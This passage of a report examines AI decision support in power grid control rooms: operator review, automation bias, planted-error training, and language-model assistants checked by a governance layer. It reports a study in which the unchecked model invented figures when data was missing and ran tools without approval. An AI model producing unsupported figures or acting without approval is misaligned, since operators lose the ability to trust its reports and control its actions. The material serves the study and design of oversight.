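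Next comes a trial alongside the old model. Both receive the same live inputs, but operators see only the old model's output. Suppose that over 60 days the new load forecast is closer by 15 MW on average, and the daily difference varies with a standard deviation of 60 MW. The Diebold–Mariano test, which *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* uses to compare forecasting models, divides the average difference by its standard error:

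$$\frac{15}{60/\sqrt{60}} \approx 1.94$$

A value above about 1.64 is significant at the 5% level, so the new model appears to be better. But if the differences on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 1.7 times as large and the value drops to 1.1. The company would then need about 130 days to reach the same confidence. It doesn't have to wait that long if the old model is failing, because then it only needs to show that the new one is no worse.

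A sixty-day summer trial includes no winter evenings, so engineers should also test the new version on last winter's data, some of it set aside before training, and on a fixed set of difficult cases, including lines A to D. The new version should be no worse in any important type of weather or load, because a better average could hide worse forecasts in storms. If the model is a switching adviser, nobody carries out the new version's proposals during the trial, so a simulator has to estimate their outcomes.

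Someone other than the person who trained the new version should approve it, and the record should include the results and any exceptions. The company can then introduce it gradually, for example in one region or on 20 of its 200 pumps. The old version should stay installed, with its data preparation and settings, so that operators can go back to it within minutes, and they should practise this in advance. Going back works when the fault is in the new version, but if the grid itself has changed, the old version will also be wrong and operators will have to use the fallback.

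## Making human review catch errors

Even a model that has passed its approval test will give some wrong recommendations, and a few will get past the automatic checks. Only the operator can then stop them. Companies often judge operator review by how many recommendations operators accept, which is a poor measure of how many errors they catch.

### What the acceptance rate hides

Suppose an operator reviews 200 recommendations in a simulator, and 20 of them are wrong.

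| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 176 | 4 | 180 |
| Wrong recommendations | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 188 | 12 | 200 |

The operator approves 12 of the tool's 20 errors, or 60%, even though a 94% acceptance rate looks about right for a tool that is correct 90% of the time. The operator catches the other eight errors but also blocks four good recommendations, making the right decision 184 times out of 200. Someone who approved everything without reading it would have been right 180 times.

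An acceptance rate of 94% is compatible with very different levels of care. An operator who refused 12 wrong recommendations and nothing else would let 40% of the errors pass, while one who refused 12 right ones would let all of them pass. The company therefore needs two other rates:

$$\text{errors passed} = \frac{12}{20} = 60\%, \qquad \text{good advice refused} = \frac{4}{180} \approx 2\%$$

Companies can rarely calculate these rates from live operations, because they often never learn which recommendations were wrong. In a simulator they know which ones are wrong, but 20 errors is a small sample. If 12 of 20 wrong recommendations pass review, the operator's true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. Narrowing the range to ten percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 90 wrong recommendations.

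### Why approval can become a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick described two forms of it in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. Participants missed events that the automated aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. On the monitoring task, participants without an aid did better than those with a very reliable but imperfect one.

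Good automatic checks can make an operator more likely to miss the remaining errors, because there are fewer to find. If 20 of 1,000 switching proposals are unsafe and the simulation catches 19 of them, the operator reviews 981 proposals, one of them unsafe. At two proposals a day, the operator sees an unsafe one about every 16 months. Its flaw is also likely to be subtle, since the simulation missed it.

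Time pressure also encourages operators to accept the AI's recommendation. For example, an operator may have 15 minutes to relieve an overloaded line and get the simulation's result after two. If finding another remedy takes eight minutes, the operator has five minutes to judge the recommendation before it is too late to refuse it safely. Loss of skill shortens that time. An operator who now seldom searches for remedies may need 13 minutes to find one, which leaves no time to judge the recommendation.

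Explanations don't reliably help reviewers catch errors. Bansal and colleagues found in a 2021 study that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. The same could happen in a control room. The explanation "C is at 111%; opening A brings it to 93%" is true, but an operator who finds it convincing may not ask what happens if B fails.

People can also trust an AI too little. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether letting people look for faults in an AI would help them decide when to rely on it. Participants believed they could outperform the AI, but they were right 64% of the time on average, while the AI was right 80% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better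 alone. A company therefore can't assume that adding a reviewer improves decisions, and has to measure how often decisions are right with and without one.

### How experienced operators decide

The people in most of these experiments were not experts, and experts often decide differently. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and found that they seldom compared options side by side. In his model of recognition-primed decision-making, an experienced person recognises a situation as a familiar type, and so knows which cues to watch, what should happen next, what goal is realistic and what the usual response is. They imagine carrying out that response and act if it seems to work. If it doesn't, they adapt it or consider the next one that comes to mind. If events don't unfold as expected, they ask whether they have misread the situation.

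*Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024), a US national laboratory's presentation on future control rooms, uses Klein's model to describe how grid operators decide. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) gives a more detailed account, in which operators draw on their knowledge of the particular grid, past events and the usual causes of common problems. In one example, the loss of a line would cause the voltage in one area to collapse to 80% of normal. The operator traces this to a large load at a substation with no equipment to support the voltage, then checks for a nearby capacitor that could raise it and for a generator that is running or able to start. The operator cuts off customers only if the voltage would still be too low.

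For operators who work by recognising familiar situations, an explanation would name the type of situation, since a ranking of the model's inputs gives them little to recognise. For the overloaded line C, it might read: "This resembles 3 September, when opening A worked, but today there is a thunderstorm near line B. Opening A should reduce the flow on C to about 250 MW." The operator can compare today with what they remember of 3 September, and will notice if the flow doesn't fall. The explanation should also follow the order of the operator's questions. If the AI recommends cutting off customers, for instance, the operator needs to see first that no capacitor or generator can solve the problem.

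The middle sentence about the storm matters most for catching errors. A familiar precedent can make wrong advice more persuasive, because the operator may stop checking once the situation seems familiar. Showing how the current situation differs from the precedent gives the operator a reason to look further. This form of explanation follows from Klein's model, but a company would still have to test it on its own operators with some wrong advice included.

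### Experiments in simulated plants and grids

The EU-funded project Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems (CISC) ran experiments in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering, had an hour of training before dealing with three faults. In one comparison, 23 people worked without AI and 25 had an AI system that predicted the next ten minutes and suggested settings. The researchers measured how long people took to switch the faulty control from automatic to manual, using data from 21 people in each group.

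| Fault | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | 276 seconds | 107 seconds | Yes |
| Nitrogen supply fails | 267 seconds | 63 seconds | Yes |
| Temperature control fails, with many alarms | 190 seconds | 117 seconds | No |

The group with the AI was much faster on the two easier faults. Its overall workload was about the same, though people reported less frustration. But when the researchers interrupted with questions about what was happening in the plant, the group with the AI gave worse answers. The researchers suggest that people who work through the written procedure take longer but understand the situation better. In a questionnaire after each fault, the two groups rated their own awareness about equally. So asking operators to rate their own awareness probably won't show a company whether they have lost track of the plant.

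The experiment didn't include deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether the weaker understanding would have led people to miss errors. In the closest case, the nitrogen fault, the adviser first attributed the problem to a control valve, then changed its diagnosis after ten seconds. Two of the researchers worked for the company whose software they used to build the adviser.

The project's observations of how people used the advice are at least as useful as the timings. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz et al., 2024) reports that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they were short of time. Those who followed both at once sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI. Others skipped crucial steps or didn't notice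 the suggestion. Participants often forgot to press the button that acknowledged a suggestion, so a log based on the button would have missed advice that people had followed.

Simpler changes to the control room can help too. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared four groups of volunteers, 92 people in total, in which each group had one more kind of support than the last. In the scenario where a temperature fault set off a flood of alarms, two groups without AI differed only in whether their alarms were ranked by importance, and the group with ranking made fewer errors. The evidence is fairly weak because this was one of 31 statistical tests on those two groups, and one or two would look significant by chance. Still, a company that installs an AI adviser and starts ranking its alarms at the same time won't know which change helped.

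In one experiment, graduate students standing in for nuclear plant operators decided faster, made fewer errors and had a lower mental workload when they used a system that matched symptoms to the right procedure for abnormal conditions. The experiment didn't measure how well they understood the plant, which was the CISC adviser's worst result.

### Tests with real operators

There is much less evidence from working grid operators. AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, has supported an evaluation of GridOptions, the Dutch tool that recommends changes to the grid's layout. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested it in the control room with all eight senior operators who used it. Each completed 11 small tasks, though four operators needed some help. Three operators, two of them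 chosen because they had done especially well, then tried more open-ended tasks and rated the tool. They gave it 92 out of 100 for usability and the lowest possible score for workload.

The trial shows that operators can use GridOptions, but not that they can catch its mistakes, because the test included no situation in which the AI gave poor advice, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. Operators sometimes skipped the last step, which was to look at the drawing of the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. Skipping it saves time when the actions are the usual ones, but an operator who does so could miss an unusual one.

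Wenskovitch and colleagues tested an early AI adviser for grid failures in a replica control room, with one expert participant who worked through seven scenarios both with and without it. The AI recommended cutting off customers too often, but the participant ignored this advice and solved every scenario without cutting anyone off. However, the participant was slower with the AI in four of the seven scenarios, although the difference was not statistically significant, and trusted it less than the written procedures in most of them. One reason was that the AI identified substations by number, while operators know them by name and can't recognise a situation quickly if they must first look up where the problem is.

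In one scenario the participant also made a mistake that no explanation would have prevented. Working with the AI on a test copy of the grid, the participant found a set of actions that cleared every violation. On the console representing the real grid, the participant then left out one of those actions, confident that fewer would be enough, and some violations remained. The final check should therefore run on the actions the operator is about to carry out, even if the recommendation has already passed.

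### What students can show about experts

Students are good at revealing faults in a design. One CISC participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. An expert in a hurry could easily make the same mistake. Advice given before people have thought about a problem is also likely to influence both students and experts.

Studies of students may not show how much an AI's suggestions influence operators. Students have few past cases to compare a suggestion with, so they have less reason to doubt a bad one. Experts may spot a bad suggestion at once, as Wenskovitch's participant did, or they may dismiss good advice because it departs from habit. A two-hour session with students also can't show what happens to operators' skills over years, since students haven't yet acquired the skills that operators might lose. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted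 Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments that follow people as they use an AI repeatedly, which is much closer to how operators would use one in a control room.

Laboratory experiments also contain far more errors than a good adviser would make. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on medical emergencies, used an AI that was right 75% of the time. The researchers wanted enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance, but not so many that participants would stop trusting the system. Experiments like this may well underestimate automation bias in practice, because people who see an error in a quarter of cases have more reason to stay alert than operators who see one every 16 months.

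### Five remedies and their costs

Operators can commit to a view before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that this and similar ways of making people think first reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses a design by user satisfaction might reject the most effective one. The participants were members of the public, so the effect on grid operators could be smaller or larger.

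Asking operators for their own view before they see the AI's also shows where errors come from. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) measured the AI's influence on participants by having them give their own assessment, see the AI's and then make a final decision. Suppose the operator's first view was right in seven of the 12 cases where an error got through. In those seven, the advice changed a good decision into a bad one. In the other five, the operator was already wrong, so hiding the advice for longer wouldn't have helped, but training might.

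Operators need time to form their own view before they see the AI's advice. A full search for a remedy takes eight minutes, but an operator needs perhaps 30 seconds to identify the problem line and the kind of action that seems right. The adviser's simulation takes two minutes anyway, so the operator loses no time if the screen holds back the proposal until the simulation finishes. If only a minute remains, the software should show the advice immediately.

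GridOptions **shows operators several options** so that they have to weigh the alternatives, which a yes-or-no question doesn't require. The operators at TenneT found it easy to use, but no published test shows that it helps them catch errors. Showing several options can't help if they all have the same flaw. For example, an optimiser that ignores the loss of a second line could offer five options that all fail N-1. The options should therefore include different kinds of action, such as switching, using a battery and doing nothing.

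More options also take longer to read. Klein's model suggests that experts under time pressure will take the first option that seems to work, so in an emergency the order of the options on the screen may matter more than how many there are. Several options suit day-ahead planning, which TenneT's tool was built for. For a decision that must be made in minutes, two or three are probably enough.

**Planting errors in the training simulator** is the most direct remedy, because it gives operators practice at catching errors and lets the company measure how many they miss. Airports do something similar with software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage. The planted errors belong only in the simulator, since a false recommendation during a real overload could cause the kind of accident the training is meant to prevent.

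Hiding one error in each regular training session seems better than running a separate test. At five minutes each, 200 test cases would take an operator almost 17 hours. A session of 40 cases with ten errors would take just over three hours, but operators would soon expect an error in every fourth case. If eight operators each face 12 planted errors a year in regular training, the company gets 96 responses, enough for a rough detection rate for the whole control room. This rate will be less precise than one based on 96 independent responses, because operators who see the same error tend to make the same mistake. Trainers should explain each error immediately afterwards. Otherwise operators may learn only that the AI is unreliable and begin to refuse good advice as well.

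Leyli-abadi and colleagues also suggest that an AI could show people patterns in their own decisions, to make them aware of their biases. Planted errors would provide the data. For example, an operator who learns that she caught nine of ten planted errors involving meters but only two of ten involving maintenance work knows to look more carefully for maintenance errors.

**Operators should record their reasons for overrides.** These reasons help the engineer find faults in the adviser, but there is little evidence that writing them makes operators more careful. It could even make them less careful, because a busy operator has an incentive to accept if accepting takes one click and refusing requires a paragraph. The form should take the same effort either way, for example a choice from a short list for both. Engineers should also review a random sample of accepted recommendations, because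 the 12 errors that passed in the example above were all accepted, so none of them would have a recorded reason for refusal.

**Operators need to practise without the AI** to keep the fallback usable and to keep enough skill to judge the AI's advice. Mussi and colleagues argue, but do not test, that systems which take over mental work must also preserve human skills. The CISC results support this indirectly, since people who worked without the AI understood the plant better. They were also two and a half to four times slower on the easier faults, which gives some idea of how much practising without the AI could slow operators down. Practising on the live grid is safest on quiet days, but quiet days don't provide practice at relieving overloads. Most practice will therefore have to happen in the simulator, which will reduce operators' time on shift.

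A company that can adopt only one of these five measures should choose planted errors, because without them it can't tell whether the other four work. Asking reviewers for their view first is the next easiest to add, if they already have to wait for the simulation.

### Does a named approver only take the blame?

A sceptic would say that all this effort serves the company more than the grid. The law may require human oversight, so the company names an operator who approves each recommendation and is responsible if something goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they had little control over. Choi and colleagues state in their presentation that the final decision belongs to the operator, not the AI. Such a rule assigns responsibility but doesn't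 by itself catch errors.

The objection is right about many approval steps. Blame can even make operators less careful. If managers ask operators to justify rejecting the AI's advice but never to justify accepting it, operators can protect themselves by accepting it, even when rejecting it would be safer for the grid.

Authority, time and information can make the operator's review more than a formality, and a company can test for each. Authority means the operator can refuse without phoning a manager or being penalised for a reasonable refusal that turns out to be wrong. Grid companies already settle some questions of authority in advance. According to Mussi and colleagues, operational rules designate a lead operator when several have to coordinate. Time means the operator can examine the advice and still have long enough to carry out the fallback. Information means the screen shows what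 would reveal an error, such as the loss of line B.

Even with all three, operators will miss some errors, so the stronger test is whether they catch errors planted in a simulator. If operators approve 60% of them, the company knows before any accident that approval is a weak safeguard, and it would be unfair to blame an operator afterwards for missing a similar error. The company could improve the screen or add an independent check, then measure again.

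Sometimes an operator can't properly review a recommendation. For example, a line may be due to disconnect in 90 seconds when a proper check takes three minutes. The company should then treat the system as automatic, even if the operator still has to click to approve the action. The managers who approved the limits within which the system may act should be accountable for the result.

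## Language-model assistants in the control room

Most AI tools in energy operations do one job, such as forecasting load or proposing a switching action. A language-model assistant answers questions in ordinary language and may call several other programs to do so. An operator about to open line A could ask what would happen if line B then failed, and the assistant would run the power-flow software and describe the result. This could make review more thorough, because the question takes seconds to ask and a hurried operator might otherwise skip it. But the operator also has to consider whether the assistant ran the right calculation and described the result correctly.

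These assistants could help operators because information in a control room is scattered. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (2024), Choi, Jain and colleagues count eight monitors per operator on average, besides the large wall displays. They estimate that an emergency like the Texas winter storm of 2021 can produce more than 100,000 alarms a day, compared with about 1,000 on an average day. In response to one request, an assistant could group the alarms by cause, find the relevant procedure and run a simulation.

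A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. "Line D would reach 96% of its limit" is a likely sentence in a description of a line failure, so the model can produce it even if no program has calculated the loading and the true figure is 125%. Forecasting models make errors too, but engineers can measure how large those errors usually are. An invented figure may have no connection to any measurement, and it reads as fluently as a correct one.

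### How far the official warning goes

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), CISA's joint guidance with ASD's ACSC, warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, partly because they can invent figures. The guidance also notes that these models typically run on business networks (levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model), potentially using data exported from the OT network.

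The warning clearly rules out letting a language model decide whether to shut down a boiler, but allows one to find a procedure or fetch yesterday's load. The hard cases are in between, such as when an assistant reports that the grid can survive the loss of B and the operator opens line A because of that report. The operator has formally made the decision, but has in effect let the language model make it if there was no time to check the report. A sensible way to follow the guidance is to let the model help with asking the question and have other software produce the answer.

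### From the question to the record

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant built for the Greek transmission grid. The language model chooses a tool and writes the commentary, while conventional software does the calculations and inserts the figures. A program called the governance layer checks every action the model proposes before it runs.

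The table shows how one request moves through this design, using the grid of lines A to D. Line A is open, and the operator asks what would happen at 15:00 if line B failed.

| Step | What happens | Done by |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tool | Proposes the line-outage simulation for line B at 15:00, in a fixed format | Language model |
| Checks | Confirms that the tool is on the approved list and that its arguments (the line and the hour) are valid | Governance layer |
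| Approval | Clicks a button to allow this simulation | Operator |
| Calculation | Finds that line D would carry 500 MW, 125% of its limit | Power-flow solver |
| Summary | Labels the result "F1: loading of line D, 125%, 15:00" | Conventional software |
| Draft answer | Writes "Losing B would overload line D, to F1" | Language model |
| Final answer | Replaces F1 with 125% and adds the source | Governance layer |
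| Record | Saves the request, arguments, approval, result and answer | Governance layer |

The approved list has nine tools, which retrieve data and notifications, describe the network, simulate it and start forecasts. None of them operates equipment. The line-outage simulation and the two tools that start forecasts need the operator's approval. When the model proposes using one of these, the governance layer issues an approval token, a code that permits a single call. The token is valid only for that operator, session, tool and set of arguments, and by default it expires after five minutes. For example, a token issued to simulate the loss of B wouldn't work for D. The operator approves with a button because a typed "OK" could be a reply to something else.

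The model isn't allowed to write figures itself. If its draft contains a number, or a label that doesn't exist, the governance layer withholds the draft and shows a plain summary of the results instead. Each answer ends with a list of the values used, with their units and times, and a line naming the tool and its arguments. When fewer than half of the expected readings are available, the operator sees an incomplete-data message instead of an answer. If the solver finds no solution, the software reports that the assessment is unavailable, because "no overloads found" would be dangerously misleading.

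The audit trail records completed calls, blocked requests and expired tokens, so an investigator can reconstruct an exchange with the assistant much as they would any other recommendation, including actions the model attempted but was not allowed to take.

### How every rule can hold while some tasks fail

Mylonas and colleagues tested four rules:

1. Only tools on the approved list run.
2. No request takes more than a set number of steps, normally five.
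3. Nothing that needs approval runs without it.
4. Every number in the answer comes from the software's results or the validated arguments.

The researchers wrote 118 tasks and ran each five times, making 590 runs. Some tasks were ordinary requests for data or simulations, while others involved invalid requests, missing data, broken services or deliberately hostile inputs. The assistant succeeded in 553 runs (93.7%) and kept all four rules in all 590, including those with hostile inputs.

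These results are compatible because the rules limit what the software will run and display, whereas success also depends on what the model chooses. Suppose an operator asks for tomorrow's wind forecast and the model retrieves the solar forecast. The operator gets the wrong number, but no rule is broken because the tool is on the list, the arguments are valid and the figure is in the database.

| Why the run didn't count as a success | Runs |
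|---|---|
| Wrong source, date, hour or number of items | 11 |
| Listed the tables it had searched instead of the names it had found | 7 |
| Proposed simulating one line when the request was for two | 3 |
| Refused, strayed off the subject, didn't look for the data or wrote output the software couldn't read | 11 |
| Too ambiguous to score automatically (two reviewers later accepted four of the five) | 5 |

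The first row is the most worrying because those answers look normal. They make up 11 of the 310 runs (about 3.5%) that asked for data or a simulation. If that rate held in practice, an operator who asked 40 such questions in a shift would get one or two answers to a question they hadn't asked. The source line would show "solar", so the operator could catch the error, but people skip routine checks, as some operators did when they tested GridOptions.

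The assistant saves effort partly by choosing the source for the operator. Getting the same result from the dashboard took five to eight steps, such as opening a panel and picking a data series, and the operator would have selected "wind" along the way. Mylonas and colleagues plan to add a list of easily confused sources, so that the software prompts the operator to choose between them before it retrieves any data. This seems better than relying on the source line, because the prompt interrupts the operator only when confusion is likely.

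### What the layer contributes

To measure the effect of the governance layer, Mylonas and colleagues removed it and ran each task three times with the same language model. The tool ran without approval in all 45 runs that required it. The software's results supported every number in only 107 (39.2%) of the 273 runs that ended in an answer. The model answered with invented values in all 30 runs where the requested data didn't exist.

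The first result was almost guaranteed, since a system with no approval step can't wait for approval. The 39.2% is more informative, but it shows the effect of removing several protections at once. Another test, on tasks with numerical answers, removed only the summaries and the check on the draft, and 93.2% of the answers were still fully supported. So a company that omits one of these protections shouldn't expect most of its answers to contain unsupported figures. Still, there is little reason to leave out the checks, since every answer was supported with the complete layer and the checks took only about 12 milliseconds of a typical two-second response.

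They also replaced the language model with a router, a simple program that picks a tool by looking for set words in the request. On the 62 tasks that asked for data or a simulation, the success rates in this comparison were 77.4% for the router and 92.5% for the language model. But 12 of the router's 14 failures were two-step tasks, which it can't do by design. It completed 48 of the other 50 (96%), while the language model succeeded in 94% of its runs on those tasks in the main test. The tasks came from templates, which suits a router, and operators probably phrase their questions less predictably. CISA advises companies to consider whether an established capability meets their needs before they turn to something more complex, and a menu may be enough where operators mostly ask the same small set of questions.

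The rules also held with three other language models, and overall success ranged from 89.8% to 94.1% across the four. A company could therefore switch models without redesigning the protections, though it would need to measure task success again. The smallest model did best, but Mylonas and colleagues had developed the instructions with that model, so its result doesn't show that small models are better.

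The 590 runs consist of five repetitions of each of 118 tasks, and repetitions of one task are far from independent, especially as the main test used a setting that minimises randomness in the model. Counting each task once, the same arithmetic as for the 59 audit records gives 95% confidence that the rules hold at least about 97.5% of the time. The figure would be 99.5% if all 590 runs were independent. The design is better evidence than either percentage, because conventional code enforces the rules and engineers can inspect it. The tests assume that nobody has tampered with this code. As a next step, Mylonas and colleagues suggest formal verification, which would prove mathematically that the code meets its specification.

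### Where a wrong answer can still get through

The language model still writes the words around the numbers. "Line C is at 111%, comfortably within its limit" would pass the check on numbers, because 111% is the solver's result and "comfortably within" contains no figure. The company can reduce this risk by having conventional software write the verdict too, since comparing 111% with 100% doesn't require a language model. The model's remaining commentary should look different on the screen, so operators can tell which parts come from the solver.

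A solver can also calculate correctly from inputs that don't match the real grid. The Greek model has 35 buses (connection points), 46 lines and 20 loads. For each simulation, the software divides the measured total demand equally among the loads. If total demand is 6,000 MW, each load gets 300 MW, even if one really draws 900 MW and another 50 MW. The lines near the largest load could then appear far from their limits when they are actually overloaded. Equal shares are good enough for testing whether the governance layer works, but in a control room the simulation should start from the state estimator's result.

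Mylonas and colleagues built the assistant, wrote the benchmark tasks and decided what counted as success. Only 87 of the 118 requests have distinct wording. They describe the study as a prototype-scale validation on one network. They have released the code and the tasks, so another grid company can repeat the test on its own network.

No operators took part, and a test program approved the model's proposals in their place. This shows that the tools wait for a click, but not whether an operator would read the proposal first. In the three runs where the model proposed one line instead of two, a busy operator might well have approved it and assumed that the result covered both. The researchers plan to compare people working with and without the assistant in a simulated control room, and to measure whether they notice answers from the wrong source. Until then, the share of errors that would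 affect an operator's decision is unknown.

### eGridGPT: testing the suggestion by simulation

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies) began an earlier project, eGridGPT. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes an 11-step process in which a language model suggests actions and a digital twin simulates them. The operator can add complications, such as a failed communication link, before the software filters out suggestions that could cause serious disruption. The operator then chooses from the remaining suggestions. Logs record when each outcome occurred and whether it came from eGridGPT or the operator.

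This process gives the language model a larger role than the Greek design does, because the model suggests actions as well as which calculation to run. Mylonas and colleagues also point out that the eGridGPT report doesn't describe any software that blocks actions the operator hasn't approved, though the system may still have it.

The two projects also differ in how the model reaches its tools. Choi and colleagues' later report describes how eGridGPT can write a short Python program to collect files and start a stability study, then write another to look for a remedy. This is more flexible than a fixed list of nine tools, but each question may produce a program that nobody has reviewed. If a program confuses kilowatts with megawatts, the solver's answer will be correct for the wrong inputs. The audit trail would have to include every generated program, and an engineer would have to read the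 code to find the mistake. A fixed list seems better for operators with minutes to decide, while generated programs may suit engineers who have time to check them.

The only result in the first report comes from matching the different names that grid companies often use for the same equipment in their operating and planning models. Staff can take weeks to do this. A language model did it within a minute, and simulations of one event with the converted and original models gave very similar results. This is a good first use because an engineer can check the matches before anyone relies on them. Engineers would also want to know how many matches were wrong, since a simulation of one event may not reveal an error elsewhere on the grid.

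*Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025), a slide presentation from the same laboratory, shows an alarm assistant that asks for a yes or no before each step. It asks whether to restart a communication link, then whether to rerun the power-flow calculation, and then whether to change the output of power stations. The questions look alike, but a mistaken yes to the second wastes a little computing time, while a mistaken yes to the third changes the physical grid. An operator who has just said yes twice may do so again out of habit. The third question should therefore look different and appear only with a simulation of the change's effects.

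Kroposki lists a "fully automated" combination of eGridGPT and the digital twin as the next step. The risk is small if this only means running simulations without being asked. If it also means changing the output of power stations, the operator no longer approves or rejects those changes, and the system becomes the kind that CISA advises companies to limit.

### Reasons that come from the evaluation

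An operator also needs to know why an assistant prefers one plan to another. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) addresses this for the local networks that deliver power to customers. After a storm, someone has to decide in what order to repair lines, close switches, start local generators and reconnect customers, giving priority to critical loads such as hospitals.

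The system works in rounds. Conventional software lists the actions possible at that moment and shortlists the most promising. A language model combines the shortlisted actions into four to six plans of three to six actions each. The software then tries every plan on a copy of the simulated network and records how much load it restores, how many critical loads this includes, and whether any voltage or line loading breaks a limit. The language model picks a plan, the system carries out only the first action, and the next round begins. In a separate call, the language model writes the explanation from the recorded results.

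In one example, the system chose to reconnect the load at bus 5. According to the explanation, this plan restored a critical load without breaking any limits, while the alternatives restored less priority-weighted load or no critical load. An engineer can check each of these reasons against the evaluation, so the explanation gives testable evidence about the choice, as Al-Refai and colleagues recommend, rather than merely rationalising it. It justifies the action well even if the model actually picked the plan for other reasons.

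The evaluation covers only the plans the language model proposed. In this example, before the evaluation began, the model had advised against line repairs and switching. The operator would see that advice in the explanation, but no calculation to support it.

The explanation is also less protected against errors than the Greek assistant's answers, because the language model writes the whole text. Chowdhury and Li instruct it to use only the recorded results. In their reliability test on the largest network, every response had the correct format, but a correctly formatted explanation can still contain errors, such as listing two restored critical loads when the plan restored one. Labels like F1 would prevent that error, and software could check claims such as "highest of all the plans" by comparing the scores.

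If the language model's choice is missing or invalid, the software picks the plan with the highest score:

$$S = \lambda_1 L + \lambda_2 N - \lambda_3 V - \lambda_4 I$$

Here $L$ is the restored load weighted by priority, $N$ is the number of critical loads restored, $V$ and $I$ measure voltage and line-loading violations, and the company sets the weights $\lambda$. Suppose two plans both stay within limits. The first has $L = 3.0$ and restores one critical load, while the second has $L = 3.4$ and restores none. With $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ both at 1, the first plan scores 4.0 and the second scores 3.4. The second would score higher only if $\lambda_2$ fell below 0.4. A company could choose every plan with this formula and use the language model only to propose them. The software could then give the exact reason for each choice, and an engineer could recalculate the scores years later.

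On simulated networks of three sizes, the system restored more priority-weighted load than a conventional search program in every comparison, by about 3% to 31%. Each comparison used 25 outage scenarios. The system carried out each action as soon as the action passed the power-flow check, so a control room would have to add an approval step.

Chowdhury and Li ran GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's online service. According to Kroposki's slides, NERC's cyber security rules don't currently allow cloud services for this kind of use. eGridGPT and the Greek assistant use models that a company can run on its own computers. Local models also make replay easier, because the company can keep the exact version it used.

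### Before a control room relies on one

None of these projects reports live use in a control room. *AVEVA PI System + AI* (Choi, 2025) still presented eGridGPT in April 2025 as a proof of concept that had drawn interest from utilities. The Greek assistant is a prototype that its developers tested on past measurements, and the restoration system has run only on simulated networks. Utilities may be using such assistants without publishing the results, but a buyer can't count unpublished use as evidence.

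A company that wants to try an assistant can start in the training simulator, where a wrong answer does no harm. It should save the questions operators ask in their own words, which will be less tidy than a benchmark's templates, and use them to test both the assistant and a simple menu. Trainers can also plant errors, such as a solar forecast in answer to a question about wind, or a simulation of one power line when the operator asked for two. If operators act on those answers without noticing the errors, displaying the source isn't protecting them, and the software should confirm the source and the power lines before it runs anything.

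## How this differs from explaining a consumer chatbot

Energy companies also use language models to answer customers' questions. Suppose a customer asks her supplier's chatbot why her monthly bill rose from £90 to £123, and an operator asks an AI system why it recommends opening line A. Both get a short explanation in plain English, but they differ in how easily they can check it and in what happens if it is wrong.

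| | Why did my bill rise? | Why open line A? |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A customer, usually without training | An operator; later perhaps an engineer or investigator |
| What they can check | Old bills, the tariff and the meter | Readings, a simulation and a neighbouring utility's report |
| Time | Days or weeks | 15 minutes |
| Cost of an error | Usually money, which the supplier can refund | An overloaded line, possibly a blackout |
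| Can anyone repeat the answer? | Often not, because the chatbot may give a different reason next time | Yes, if the company has kept the inputs and the model version |
| Who keeps the record | The supplier, which is also the other side in a dispute | The grid company, ideally with hashes held outside it |
| What the person can do | Ask for a human agent, complain or change supplier | Refuse, choose another option or turn the adviser off |

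The contrast is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Zech and colleagues, who develop AI controls for heating and lighting, describe the difference between digital and physical failures as one of degree. Bad predictions in ordinary software also lose companies money and trust, but a company can often recover by restoring the previous version, which wouldn't bring back wasted energy or undo wear on a machine. A chatbot's error can have physical consequences too. If a customer who depends on medical equipment at home asks whether tomorrow's engineering works will cut off her power, a wrong "no" could endanger her life.

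### What a chatbot's explanation is

The increase in the customer's bill can be explained exactly. She used 300 kilowatt-hours (kWh) last month at 25p each and 400 kWh this month at 27p, and paid a fixed charge of £15 both times, so her bill rose by £33. The extra 100 kWh would have cost £25 at the old price, and the price rise would have added £6 to the cost of the old usage. The remaining £2 comes from paying the extra 2p on each of the extra 100 kWh. The Shapley formula would split that £2 equally, attributing £26 of the increase to usage and £7 to price.

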